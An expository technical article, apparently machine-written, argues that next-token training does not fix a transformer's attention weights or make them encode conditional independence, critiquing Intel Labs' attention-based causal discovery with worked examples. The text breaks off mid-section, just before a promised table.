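# Why next-token training does not fix a transformer's attention weights or make them encode conditional independence

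## Next-token loss, attention matrices and conditional independence

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at every position, assigns a probability to each token that might come next. Tables of numbers called attention weights set how much each position draws on earlier positions and on itself. These tables are easy to extract, and they seem to show how tokens are related. If position 7 gives most of its weight to position 2, for example, token 2 may matter to token 7. Some researchers also infer causal structure from the tables. Whether that inference is sound depends on how training shapes the weights, which it does only indirectly, through the model's predictions.

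### What the loss measures

*Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) gives pseudocode for the training procedure. The model estimates the probability of a whole sequence by multiplying the probability of the first token by that of the second given the first, and so on to the end. Training adjusts the model's weights step by step to lower the next-token loss, which is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. A token given probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, while one given probability 1/2 adds about 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

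Take a single context $c$, and write $p(y\mid c)$ for the true probability that token $y$ follows it and $q(y\mid c)$ for the model's. Adding and subtracting $\log p$ splits the average loss in that context into two parts:

$$-\sum_y p(y\mid c)\log q(y\mid c)=\underbrace{-\sum_y p(y\mid c)\log p(y\mid c)}_{\text{entropy of the data}}+\underbrace{\sum_y p(y\mid c)\log\frac{p(y\mid c)}{q(y\mid c)}}_{\text{divergence of } q \text{ from } p}$$

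The entropy depends only on the data, so no model can lower it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when $q$ and $p$ agree on every token. Suppose "tea" follows some context three times in four and "coffee" one time in four. The entropy is then 0.562 nats. A model that gives each word probability 1/2 has a loss of 0.693 nats, of which 0.131 is divergence. The loss falls to 0.562 only if the model predicts 3/4 for "tea" and 1/4 for "coffee".

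*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) relies on the identity that the divergence between the true and modelled distributions over whole texts equals the expected next-token divergence summed over positions. A model that gets every next-token distribution right therefore also gets the distribution over whole texts right.

The floor is well above zero for real text. *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* (2026), a particle-physics study that borrows the language-model set-up, takes 1.69 nats as the irreducible loss of text, from the 2022 "Chinchilla" scaling study by Hoffmann and colleagues. That is the uncertainty of a choice among about 5.4 equally likely tokens, out of a vocabulary of 32,000. The physicists' own data, with a vocabulary of almost the same size, have a floor of 7.19 nats, or about 1,330 equally likely tokens. (Both numbers are constants extrapolated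 from fitted curves, so they are estimates of the entropy and no more than that.)

A minimiser is a setting of the model's weights that reaches the lowest possible next-token loss. If the architecture can represent the true distribution, a minimiser predicts exactly that distribution. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) lists enough data, a sufficiently expressive architecture and effective optimisation as the requirements for training to achieve this. However, most contexts in a training set have only a few continuations, and the softmax that produces the model's probabilities cannot output an exact zero from finite inputs. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) shows that in such cases the loss can approach the entropy of the training data without reaching it, so "minimiser" is sometimes shorthand for settings whose loss is arbitrarily close to that entropy.

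For attention, the important thing about the formula is what it leaves out. It contains $p$ and $q$ and nothing else. There is no term for attention weights, for the number of layers, or for anything between the input and the prediction. If two models give the same $q$ in every context, they have the same loss, whatever goes on inside them. (In practice engineers often add a penalty on large weights, known as weight decay, and that does distinguish between such models. It is an addition to the next-token loss and forms no part of it.)

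### What an attention head computes

The model first turns each token into a vector and adds a vector that marks the token's position. These sums form the rows of a matrix $X$, one row per position. An attention head has three learned weight matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$. Multiplying row $i$ of $X$ by each of them gives a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. Position $i$ contributes $v_i$, multiplied by an attention weight, to the head's output.

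The head then computes a score for every pair of positions, $s_{ij}=q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. The causal mask sets the score to minus infinity wherever $j$ comes after $i$, which keeps the model from using the very tokens it has to predict. A softmax turns each row of scores into weights, and the weights mix the value vectors:

$$A_{ij}=\frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{k\le i}\exp(s_{ik})}\quad (j\le i),\qquad z_i=\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad\text{or}\qquad Z=AV.$$

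$A$ is the attention matrix: for one head and one input, a table of non-negative weights in which each row sums to 1. (In the pseudocode of Phuong and Hutter all the matrices are transposed, so there the columns sum to 1.)

With three tokens, suppose the scores in the second row are equal, and those in the third are 0, 1.10 and 0. The exponentials in the third row are 1, 3 and 1, and dividing by their sum gives the weights:

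| | from position 1 | from position 2 | from position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| position 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| position 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| position 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

If the value vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the head's output at position 3 is (0.4, 0.8). The 1 in the top row carries no information about the text, because the first position can attend only to itself. The zeros above the diagonal come from the mask. Weights below the diagonal can be tiny but never exactly zero, because the exponential of a finite score is always positive. Inferring a missing link from the table therefore requires a cut-off or a statistical test.

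A layer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own weight matrices. It concatenates their outputs, multiplies the result by another matrix and adds the product to $X$. A feed-forward network then processes each position separately and adds its output too. The next layer takes this sum as its input. The vector at each position, to which every layer adds its output, is called the residual stream. After the last layer, a final matrix and a softmax turn it into the prediction.

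Only attention carries information from one position to another, as Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2025) stress in *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*. But a model with 12 layers of 12 heads produces 144 attention matrices for every input, and information from position 2 may pass through position 5 before it reaches position 7. Above the first layer, the weights connect vectors that already mix several words, so the rows and columns of a matrix no longer stand for single words. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) object to the many visualisations that ignore this in *On Identifiability in Transformers*.

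The same paper distinguishes attention weights from the model's parameters. The parameters, such as $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, are fixed after training, while the model computes the attention matrix $A$ afresh from each input. So "the attention matrix is not unique" can mean two different things.

One can hold the trained model and the input fixed, and ask whether some other matrix in place of $A$ would have given the same output. Brunner and colleagues use the word in this sense: they count the attention weights of a head as identifiable, for a given input, if the head's output determines them uniquely. Or one can hold the data and the loss fixed, and ask whether another trained model does equally well with different attention matrices on every input. An answer to the question about one input does not settle the question about trained models. An alternative matrix that works for a single sentence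 may be one that no choice of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ would produce across all sentences. Conversely, two models may use different attention although in each of them the output of every head pins down its weights. (When Rohekar and colleagues write that a GPT model estimates its attention matrix "uniquely" for each sequence, they mean separately for each sequence, and neither kind of uniqueness follows.)

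### Conditional independence and causal graphs

$X$ is independent of $Y$ given $Z$ when $p(x\mid y,z)=p(x\mid z)$, which means that once $Z$ is known, learning $Y$ does not change the probabilities for $X$. In an older phrase, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) also uses, $Z$ "screens off" $Y$ from $X$.

Causal graphs are one source of such independences. In a causal graph, an arrow runs from each variable to the variables it directly affects. The graph represents a structural causal model, a set of equations that gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and its own noise. For example, suppose three variables with values 0 or 1 form a chain 1 → 2 → 3. A fair coin sets variable 1. Variable 2 copies variable 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the opposite value, and variable 3 copies variable 2 in the same way. Variables 1 and 3 then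 agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so they are dependent. But they are independent given variable 2, because variable 3 matches variable 2 with probability 0.9 whatever the value of variable 1.

In the fork 1 ← 2 → 3, the coin sets variable 2, and variables 1 and 3 each copy it with probability 0.9. Each of the eight possible combinations has the same probability as in the chain, so no amount of observation can tell the two apart. An experiment can, because setting variable 1 to 1 by hand raises the probability that variable 3 is 1 to 0.82 in the chain but leaves it at 0.5 in the fork. Spirtes and Zhang (2016), in *Causal discovery and inference*, explain that a probability model specifies one distribution, whereas a causal model specifies one for every possible manipulation, including the manipulation that does nothing.

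Two assumptions connect graphs to independences. Under the causal Markov assumption, every variable is independent of its non-effects given its direct causes, provided the graph includes every common cause of its variables. This lets us infer independences in the data from the graph. For example, the chain has no arrow from 1 to 3, so 1 and 3 must be independent given 2.

An independence in the data need not follow from the causal graph, because it can also arise by accident. Let $X_2=2X_1+U_2$ and $X_3=X_2-2X_1+U_3$, where $U_2$ and $U_3$ are independent noise. Then $X_3=U_2+U_3$, so $X_3$ is independent of $X_1$ even though $X_1$ is a direct cause of it. The direct effect exactly cancels the effect through $X_2$. Faithfulness is the assumption that this never happens, so that every independence in the data follows from the causal graph. Spirtes and Zhang defend it mainly by arguing that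 exact cancellation requires perfectly matched coefficients, which have probability zero under any smooth distribution over coefficients. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a slightly weaker defense. Since cancellation remains possible, it treats faithfulness as a methodological preference for graphs that explain an independence over graphs that merely allow it.

Even under both assumptions, several graphs often fit the same independences. The chain 1 → 2 → 3, the reversed chain 1 ← 2 ← 3 and the fork 1 ← 2 → 3 all imply that 1 and 3 are dependent but independent given 2, and they imply no other independences. Graphs that imply the same independences are called Markov equivalent, and together they form an equivalence class. The collider 1 → 2 ← 3 belongs to a different class, because it makes 1 and 3 independent, but dependent given 2. Extra assumptions about the equations can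 sometimes identify a single graph. But the distribution identifies at most the equivalence class when the variables are discrete and the equations are unrestricted, which is the natural description of tokens, or when the equations are linear with Gaussian noise.

Tokens come in an order, which can help identify the causal graph behind them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a theorem by Judea Pearl that the distribution determines the graph if only earlier variables can cause later ones, there are no hidden variables, every combination of values has positive probability, and the graph satisfies the Markov condition with no superfluous arrows. Text fits these conditions poorly. The topic a writer has in mind influences many words at once but is not itself a token in the sequence. Later words can also influence earlier ones, as when a writer puts "an" before "apple" because of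 the noun that follows.

The causal mask does not affect this. Phuong and Hutter call masked attention "causal" in the engineering sense, meaning only that a position uses nothing that comes after it. The mask lets position 3 use information from position 1, but that does not show whether token 1 influenced token 3 in the process that produced the text.

Conditional independence is ordinarily a property of a distribution. Here that is the distribution of all sequences, and independence between token positions under it can be called population independence. An attention matrix, however, belongs to one sequence, in which each token has one value and nothing varies. To get independences out of a single matrix, one has to treat the tokens of that sequence as variables and calculate from the attention weights how they would vary together. Rohekar and colleagues propose to build a causal graph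 from the resulting per-sequence independences. They observe that nothing in the GPT architecture prevents a model from learning independences between tokens, which is a much weaker claim than that training requires the model to learn them. It remains to ask whether reaching the lowest possible next-token loss fixes the attention matrix, and whether that matrix shows which tokens are independent of which, given the others.

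## The argument that attention encodes a causal graph

A group at Intel Labs has argued in two papers that an attention matrix holds this information, and has built algorithms to extract it. *Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers* (Rohekar, Gurwicz and Nisimov, 2023) uses BERT, a transformer that processes a whole text at once and learns by filling in masked tokens. In 2025, Rohekar and colleagues adapted the method to GPT models, which process text from left to right and learn by next-token prediction.

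Standard causal discovery methods assume that a single graph produced all the data, which the group argues is often false. Two people may choose films for different reasons, and a graph fitted to everyone's viewing history may not describe any one person's choices. A transformer computes a new attention matrix for every sequence, so a graph taken from that matrix could differ between viewers or sentences.

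### Matching a head to a causal model

The argument starts from a linear structural causal model, in which each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus its own noise. Let $G_{ij}$ be the direct effect of variable $j$ on variable $i$. Then

$$X=GX+U,\qquad\text{so}\qquad X=(I-G)^{-1}U.$$

(The 2023 version also gives each noise term its own scale, which these formulas leave out.) If causes come before their effects in the list of variables, $G$ has non-zero entries only below the diagonal, and the inverse equals $I+G+G^2+\dots+G^{n-1}$. The entries of $G^2$ add up the effects along two-step paths, those of $G^3$ along three-step paths, and so on. The inverse therefore contains total effects. If $X_2=2X_1+U_2$ and $X_3=3X_2+U_3$, variable 1 has no direct effect on variable 3, but the inverse has a 6 in row 3, column 1.

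A head's output has the same form, $Z=AV$. Each column of $V$ holds one number for each position. Rohekar and colleagues treat such a column as the noise $U$, the matching column of $Z$ as $X$, and $A$ as $(I-G)^{-1}$. On this reading, the attention weight $A_{ij}$ measures the total effect of token $j$ on token $i$ through every path, and the direct effects have to be inferred from these totals.

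They make the match through covariances:

$$C_X=(I-G)^{-1}C_U\big((I-G)^{-1}\big)^{\top},\qquad C_Z=A\,C_V\,A^{\top}.$$

The noise terms of a causal model are independent of each other, so $C_U$ is diagonal, and if their scales are equal it is the identity matrix. They argue that the head's $C_V$ also approaches the identity, by the central limit theorem, because the columns of $V$ are projections onto many different directions. Then $C_Z=AA^{\top}$, which depends only on the attention weights, and setting $C_X=C_Z$ completes the match between the causal model and the head.

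The next step turns the covariances into a graph. Rescaling $AA^{\top}$ gives a correlation $r_{ij}$ for every pair of tokens, and the correlations give partial correlations. For tokens 1 and 3 with token 2 held fixed, the formula is

$$r_{13\cdot 2}=\frac{r_{13}-r_{12}\,r_{23}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{12}^2)(1-r_{23}^2)}}.$$

For Gaussian variables, a partial correlation of zero means conditional independence. A constraint-based algorithm begins with a link between every pair of tokens and deletes a link whenever the pair is independent given some set of other tokens. It then works out which of the remaining links must point in a particular direction. Rohekar and colleagues use ICD (iterative causal discovery), which tries small conditioning sets first. It produces a partial ancestral graph, which represents a class of causal graphs and allows for hidden common causes. Each end of a link has an arrowhead,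 a tail, or a circle if the tests don't determine which of the two it should be. They call the whole procedure ABCD, for attention-based causal discovery.

Their program CLEANN uses the graphs to explain predictions. It adds the model's prediction to the input, extracts the last layer's attention matrix and builds a graph from it. It then looks for a small set of tokens, close to the prediction in the graph, whose removal changes the prediction. In one film review that BERT classified as negative, CLEANN picked out "bad" and "but". Two older methods that search by raw attention weight also found "bad", but each added an irrelevant word ("pizza" and "cinema"). Across 25,000 reviews of 60 tokens each, CLEANN's sets averaged 3.53 tokens, compared with 6.41 and 13.14 for the older methods. With a film recommender, its sets were smaller than those of the simpler older method in about 25% of viewing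 sessions and larger in about 10%.

These results are weaker evidence about causal graphs than they may seem. CLEANN removes each candidate set, runs the model again and stops at the first set that changes the prediction, so every set it returns passes the test, however good or bad the graph is. The graph only determines which sets the program tries and in what order. The small sets are decent evidence that partial correlations guide this search better than raw weights do. But the search only identifies tokens BERT relies on, and provides no evidence about how the reviewer came to write them.

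### The version for GPT

The causal mask makes a GPT model's attention matrix lower triangular, and Rohekar and colleagues use this to tighten the match. Let $D$ be the diagonal part of $A$. Dividing each row by its diagonal entry gives

$$L=D^{-1}A,\qquad L_{ij}=\exp(s_{ij}-s_{ii}),$$

where the $s_{ij}$ are the scores before the softmax. $L$ has ones on the diagonal and zeros above it, and so does $(I-G)^{-1}$. The equation is now

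$$LL^{\top}=(I-G)^{-1}\big((I-G)^{-1}\big)^{\top}.$$

Two matrices of this shape can satisfy the equation only if they are equal (this is the uniqueness of the Cholesky factorisation), so $L=(I-G)^{-1}$.

The three-token matrix from the previous section can serve as an example. Its rows are (1, 0, 0), (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). Dividing by the diagonal gives (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 1). Inverting that matrix and subtracting the result from $I$ gives $G$, which corresponds to the equations

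$$X_2=X_1+U_2,\qquad X_3=-2X_1+3X_2+U_3.$$

The total effect of token 1 on token 3 is $-2+3\times1=1$, as $L$ requires. The direct effect is negative, although attention weights never are.

Dividing by $D$ only multiplies each row by a positive constant. Rescaling variables does not change their correlations, so $AA^{\top}$ and $LL^{\top}$ give the same correlations, partial correlations and graph. The division does add a set of coefficients, and with them a definite claim about what the attention weights mean.

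The text order also simplifies the search. The algorithm sets the last token aside, learns the graph over the earlier tokens by the same method, links the last token to all of them and tests only the new links. This is valid if later tokens cannot cause earlier ones, an assumption the group bases on the mask. Each head in the last layer gets its own graph for each sequence. Rohekar and colleagues accept that the attention matrix contains only associations, and they rely on the causal Markov and faithfulness assumptions to infer causes from them.

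They add that, as a text grows, a new token may reveal its own links to earlier tokens but should not change the links among those tokens. The mask already guarantees this for the coefficients, even in a model with random weights. Earlier positions cannot attend to the new token, so their rows of $A$ and $G$ do not change.

### Every attention matrix has a solution

Neither paper draws the following consequence, but it takes only a few lines. Under a causal mask every diagonal entry of $A$ is positive, because the softmax never gives exactly zero to a position that the mask allows. So $D$ has an inverse and $L$ exists. $L$ is triangular with ones on its diagonal, so its determinant is 1 and it has an inverse of the same shape. Therefore

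$$G=I-(D^{-1}A)^{-1}$$

always exists, and it has zeros on and above its diagonal, which is all that a linear causal model in text order requires. This holds for a well-trained model, for a model with random weights, and for a table of positive weights that somebody has made up.

Counting free entries leads to the same conclusion. For $n$ tokens, $A$ has $n(n-1)/2$ free entries because each row sums to 1, and $G$ has the same number. The equation rewrites one list of numbers as another of the same length. Every attention matrix satisfies it, so satisfying it is no evidence that training produced a causal model.

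The BERT version of the argument constrains the graph even less. If $A$ is invertible, $AA^{\top}$ has a triangular factor for every ordering of the tokens, and each ordering gives a linear causal model that fits exactly. Ten tokens have 3,628,800 orderings. Rohekar and colleagues say that a linear-Gaussian causal model with the same pairwise associations exists, then ask whether its graph can be recovered from the attention weights. A prior question is whether there is any fact about the text for that graph to match.

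One might reply that the content lies in the zeros of $G$. Most attention matrices should give a graph with a link between every pair, so if a trained model gives a sparse one, perhaps it has learned something. In the three-token case the direct link from 1 to 3 vanishes when $L_{31}=L_{32}L_{21}$, or in terms of the scores when

$$s_{31}+s_{22}=s_{32}+s_{21}.$$

A head can satisfy this equation without learning anything. The two sides are equal whenever its scores depend only on the token attended to, so that every position ranks the earlier tokens in the same way. The same cancellation occurs for any number of tokens, and the graph is always the sparse chain 1 → 2 → 3 → … → n, whatever the text. This happens when a head attends evenly to everything, as it does if $W_Q$ is zero, or when every position gives nearly all its weight to the first token.

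Conversely, a head that looks like a chain need not give one. Below are three heads and the causal models that the equation assigns to them:

| Head | Attention from position 2 | Attention from position 3 | Equation for $X_3$ (noise omitted) | Partial correlation of 1 and 3 given 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| attends evenly | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | $X_2$ | 0 |
| the earlier example | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | $-2X_1+3X_2$ | −0.82 |
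| attends to the previous token | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | $-9701X_1+98X_2$ | −1.00 (rounded) |

In the last row, position 3 gives token 1 almost no weight, yet the method finds an enormous direct effect of token 1 on token 3 because $L$ contains total effects. Token 1 has a large effect on token 2, which has a large effect on token 3, so the total effect of token 1 on token 3 should be huge. But its entry in $L$ is 1, so the direct effect must have the opposite sign and be large enough to make up the difference.

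The method can never find exact marginal independence, which is independence when no other variable is held fixed. All the entries of $L$ on and below the diagonal are positive, and every entry of $LL^{\top}$ is a sum of products of them, so any two tokens have a positive correlation. The same is true of BERT, where all the entries of $A$ are positive. In the collider 1 → 2 ← 3, for example, variables 1 and 3 are marginally independent, but a softmax attention matrix can only make their correlation small, so the method relies on a statistical test to judge them independent.

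### Independence within one sequence and across all sequences

Population independence is about variation across texts, but the Intel group's calculation uses only one text and takes the covariance across the columns of $V$. Each column is one coordinate of the value vectors, and the calculation treats it as one draw of the noise. A correlation between tokens 1 and 3 then means that the head's outputs at those positions tend to be high or low in the same coordinates. Nothing in the definitions connects this with word frequencies in texts.

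Even in a model with the lowest possible loss, the attention weights may not reflect conditional independence at all. Suppose every text consists of a start marker and three tokens, each +1 or −1. Two independent fair coin flips set tokens 1 and 2, and token 3 copies token 1 with probability 0.9. Tokens 1 and 2 are then independent, while token 3 depends on token 1 whatever the value of token 2.

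Suppose a model has one layer and one head that attends evenly, and each token's value is the token itself, with 0 for the start marker. After the model reads tokens 1 and 2, the head's output is their sum divided by 3. The residual stream also holds token 2, so the feed-forward network can subtract it, recover token 1 and predict that token 3 matches token 1 with probability 0.9. For tokens 1 and 2, the model predicts one half for each value. These are the true probabilities, so the model minimises the next-token loss. But because its attention is even, the method returns the chain 1 → 2 → 3, in which tokens 1 and 2 are dependent and tokens 1 and 3 are independent given 2. In the texts, tokens 1 and 2 are independent, and tokens 1 and 3 are dependent given 2.

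Relations specific to a single sequence can still be meaningful. In Othello a move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs, and whether it does can depend on particular earlier moves in that game and on no others. Rohekar and colleagues show a four-move opening in which the second move did not depend on the first, the third depended only on the first, and the fourth depended on the first and second. Their graph for that opening has exactly these links. Averaging over all games would blur them. The example is persuasive because the rules of Othello determine which moves made which others possible, without any reference to attention. Ordinary sentences have no comparable rules, so one would have to define what it means for one word to cause another in a sentence before a graph of those relations could be right or wrong.

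The formal set-up does not fill this gap. In 2023 Rohekar and colleagues assumed that a structural causal model with its own graph generated each sequence, but any sequence meets that condition. It could have come from a model with no arrows, in which each token depends only on its own noise term, or from a model with an arrow between every pair of tokens. One text gives one value per token, which is too little data to choose between these models. If many texts share a graph, token frequencies across them can help, but the independences in question are then population independences again, at least within that group of texts.

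### The assumptions behind the match

Replacing $A\,C_V A^{\top}$ with $AA^{\top}$ requires the values at different positions to be uncorrelated and have equal variance. The central limit theorem does not guarantee this. It establishes that suitably scaled sums of many independent terms become approximately Gaussian, but whether two such sums are correlated depends on the terms they share.

The values are $V=YW_V$, where $Y$ is the matrix of vectors that enter the layer. If the columns of $W_V$ are independent random directions with mean zero and the same variance in every coordinate, then $C_V$, the covariance of the values, is proportional to $YY^{\top}$, the matrix of dot products between the incoming vectors. This matrix is proportional to the identity only if those vectors are all orthogonal and equally long. In "the cat saw the dog", the two occurrences of "the" enter the first layer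 with vectors that differ only in their positional part, so their values will usually be strongly correlated. By the last layer the vectors also contain context, which may separate them, but nothing forces them to be orthogonal, and they cannot all be orthogonal if there are more tokens than coordinates. The assumption about $W_V$ is also generous, because training does not leave its columns random.

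If $C_V$ is not the identity, $AA^{\top}$ is not the covariance of the head's outputs, and an independence calculated from it may not hold for those outputs. The assumption that $C_V$ is the identity is easy to check, since the model computes $V$ in the same pass as $A$.

The Intel group uses the last layer because it is the last place where one token's vector can affect another's. The group treats the earlier layers as estimating the context, which enters the final causal model as the values of its noise terms. But an earlier layer may already have moved all the relevant information to position 7, in which case the last layer has nothing to add. Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference Through Next-Token Prediction*, decoded a causal model from the residual stream of a network trained on next tokens, and when they altered it there, the network's output changed in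 predictable ways. This shows that a network can hold a usable causal model in its residual stream, which the Intel group's method does not examine, although the attention matrices may have held the same structure.

The main formal result of the 2023 paper, Theorem 1, depends on this choice. Its Assumption 1 requires that each sequence have a causal model and that each output vector uniquely represent its input token. The second requirement seems reasonable for BERT, which learns to predict the token at a position from the vector at that position. Under the theorem, the true graph of a sequence belongs to the class that a sound algorithm finds from $AA^{\top}$, where $A$ is the attention matrix of the deepest layer. In the proof, Rohekar and colleagues reason that the causal graph over the output vectors is the same as the graph over the tokens, since each vector stands for one token. They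 then calculate the graph over the vectors from the attention matrix.

The first half of that reasoning holds for population independence. Replacing a token in every text with a code that identifies it does not change the dependences across texts. But the second half uses the covariance across columns within a single text, which is taken over a different distribution. So the proof establishes a link for population independence and then applies it to independence within a text.

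Suppose the earlier layers of a BERT model gather all the context, and in the last layer each position attends only to itself. (A softmax can come arbitrarily close to this.) The final vectors can still identify their tokens, as Assumption 1 requires. But $A$ and $AA^{\top}$ are both the identity matrix, so the algorithm classifies all the tokens as independent, even if the text came from a causal model with many arrows. This model could predict perfectly well, yet Rohekar and colleagues expected ABCD to return a perfect result for a transformer with perfect accuracy, as long as the causal Markov and faithfulness assumptions hold.

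The theorem's assumption is harder to defend for GPT. GPT uses the output vector at a position to predict the next token, so the vector is the same whether "tea" or "coffee" follows. It represents a distribution over tokens and does not identify the one that occurs.

The shift by one position also conflicts with a requirement of structural causal models, that a variable's noise be independent of the variables before it. In "hot tea please", the output at "hot" is the variable for the second word, because it predicts that word. The value vector at "tea" is the noise term for the third word. The model computes this noise from "tea", and the variable before it is the model's prediction of "tea", so across texts the two will be related whenever the model predicts well.

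### How many observations lie behind a p-value

Since no two tokens are ever exactly uncorrelated, the graph depends on where the test draws the line. Rohekar and colleagues use Fisher's z-test with a significance level of 0.01. The code in GeneNetwork's *cond_indep_fisher_z*, a standard implementation, computes the statistic

$$W=\sqrt{N-|S|-3}\;\cdot\;\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r},$$

where $r$ is the partial correlation, $|S|$ the number of variables held fixed and $N$ the sample size. The test declares a dependence when $|W|$ exceeds about 2.58. As the software documentation at Quantargo explains, $N$ is the number of observations used to estimate the correlation matrix.

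Neither of the Intel papers gives its $N$, and the right value is not obvious, because the correlations come from a formula applied to one attention matrix, with no sampling. If the columns of $V$ count as draws, $N$ could be the number of columns, which is 64 in many models. With one variable held fixed, the test would then keep a link if the partial correlation were above 0.32 in size. With $N=1{,}000$ it would keep everything above 0.08. In the example with a partial correlation of −0.82, tokens 1 and 3 test as independent given token 2 if $N$ is 9 and as dependent if $N$ is 10. The choice of $N$ therefore partly determines how many arrows the graph has.

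The same problem affects the confidence score in the group's experiments. The score, $R$, is the entropy of the p-values at or above 0.01 minus the entropy of those below. It is based on the idea that p-values spread out evenly when two variables are independent, which is true only if the test uses the right sample size. The manual for *PartialCovariances*, a routine in the commercial statistics library IMSL, warns that when the degrees of freedom are unknown, the p-values may be useful for comparison but should not be treated as actual probabilities. So a higher $R$ in one head than in another may still mean something, but a p-value of 0.01 does not mean a one per cent chance of a false link.

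### What the authors claim

The group's statements vary considerably in strength. The weakest is that the GPT architecture does not prevent a model from learning conditional independences. This is true, and the examples above do not contradict it. Someone could choose scores by hand so that $G$ matched a given graph with positive effects, and training might happen to find similar scores.

In the introduction to their 2025 paper, Rohekar and colleagues go further and propose that training may favour a causal model over one built on surface statistics because the causal model is more compact. This is a hypothesis about which of several good solutions training tends to reach. They suppose that either model would be sufficient to predict the next token, and if so, the loss cannot select between them.

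At the end of the paper, Rohekar and colleagues write that they have demonstrated that GPT implicitly learns to represent causal structures in its attention heads. In a lay summary for ICML, they also say that the models could internalise the mechanics of chess and Othello and were not simply mimicking the sequences they had seen. These claims are about particular trained models and rest on an association between $R$ and legal moves.

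None of this implies that a minimal loss forces attention to encode the right graph. The three-token model that attends evenly minimises the loss but encodes a wrong graph. *Transformers Are Uninterpretable with Myopic Methods* (Wen et al., 2023) reports that, in practice, standard training also reaches vastly different solutions to the same task, and warns that claims based on individual heads or weight matrices can mislead.

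## Different attention weights with the same head output

A head affects the rest of the model only through the output it adds to the residual stream. So if two attention matrices $A$ and $A'$ give the same output for the same value vectors, $AV=A'V$, the model makes the same prediction with either and has the same next-token loss. Brunner and colleagues proved that on long inputs, a head's output is almost always compatible with infinitely many attention matrices.

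### Why long inputs leave the weights open

Take one row of the matrix, with weights $a=(a_1,\dots,a_n)$ on the $n$ tokens it can see. The head multiplies $a$ by $V$ and then by an output matrix $H$, so the residual stream receives $aT$, where $T=VH$. Let $d_v$ be the length of the value vectors, also called the head dimension. $V$ has $n$ rows and $d_v$ columns, and a product of matrices cannot have a higher rank than any of its factors, so

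$$\operatorname{rank}(T)\le\min(n,d_v).$$

The null space consists of all changes $\delta$ to the row for which $\delta T=0$. Its dimension is $n-\operatorname{rank}(T)$, which is at least $n-d_v$. If the input is longer than the head dimension, the row can therefore change in some directions without affecting the output.

To remain a valid row of attention weights, the new row must have non-negative entries that sum to 1. The entries of $\delta$ must therefore sum to 0, which adds one linear equation and leaves at least $n-d_v-1$ dimensions. Since a softmax gives every visible token a positive weight, a small enough step in any direction keeps the weights non-negative. Brunner and colleagues give the largest allowed step as the smallest ratio of a token's current weight to the rate at which it loses weight, among all tokens that lose weight.

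A row that puts all its weight on one token is an exception (though a softmax can only approach such a row). The other weights are already zero and can only rise, so the row can change without affecting the output only if a weighted average of the other value vectors equals that of the favoured token. With one-dimensional values 1, 2 and 3, a row that attends only to the token with value 2 has the same output as one that splits its weight equally between the other two. But no other row has the same output as one that attends only to the token with value 3. If a few hundred value vectors are scattered at random in 64 dimensions, hardly any of them is a weighted average of the others. Sharply focused heads therefore tend to have much less freedom than diffuse ones.

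BERT's longest inputs have 512 tokens, so each row of attention weights has 512 entries that sum to 1, or 511 free numbers. Its value vectors have 64 coordinates, so a head's output fixes at most 64 of those numbers and leaves at least 447 open. If a long-context model had value vectors of length 128 and read a million tokens, the output at the last position would fix at most 128 of 999,999 free numbers and leave at least 999,871 open.

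Under a causal mask, $n$ is the number of positions a row can see. With a head dimension of 64, the weights are therefore guaranteed to have freedom to vary without changing the output from position 66 onward, and this freedom grows by one dimension with each later position. Before position 66, the output determines the weights unless the value vectors are dependent. The film reviews in the Intel group's 2023 experiments had 60 tokens, so this problem probably does not affect those results. An Othello game has at most 60 moves, which is also below the threshold for heads of that size.

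### One output and several causal graphs

A small example shows what the freedom does to a causal graph. Suppose three tokens have the one-dimensional values 1, 2 and 3. Position 1 can attend only to itself, and position 2 has the weights 0.5 and 0.5. Two possible rows for position 3 are (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) and (0.35, 0.05, 0.6), and both give the same output:

$$0.25\cdot1+0.25\cdot2+0.5\cdot3=2.25,\qquad 0.35\cdot1+0.05\cdot2+0.6\cdot3=2.25.$$

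They differ by (0.1, −0.2, 0.1), which is a multiple of (1, −2, 1). Moving along that direction gives every row with this output:

$$(0.25+t,\;\;0.25-2t,\;\;0.5+t),\qquad -0.25<t<0.125.$$

Rohekar and colleagues compute the direct effects as $G=I-(D^{-1}A)^{-1}$. Dividing row 2 by its last entry gives (1, 1), so token 1 has an effect of 1 on token 2 in every case. Dividing (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) by its last entry gives (0.5, 0.5, 1), so the total effect of token 1 on token 3 is 0.5. The path through token 2 accounts for all of it (1 × 0.5), so the direct effect is 0 and the graph is the chain 1 → 2 → 3.

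The other row becomes (0.583, 0.083, 1). The path through token 2 now accounts for only 0.083 of the total effect of 0.583, which leaves a direct effect of 0.5. The correlations confirm the difference. For the chain they are $r_{12}=0.707$, $r_{23}=0.577$ and $r_{13}=0.408$, and since 0.707 × 0.577 = 0.408, the partial correlation of tokens 1 and 3 given token 2 is zero. For the other row, $r_{12}$ is the same, but $r_{23}=0.406$ and $r_{13}=0.503$, so

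$$r_{13\cdot2}=\frac{0.503-0.707\times0.406}{\sqrt{(1-0.707^2)(1-0.406^2)}}=\frac13.$$

The table adds one more row of weights and the limit in which token 2 gets no weight:

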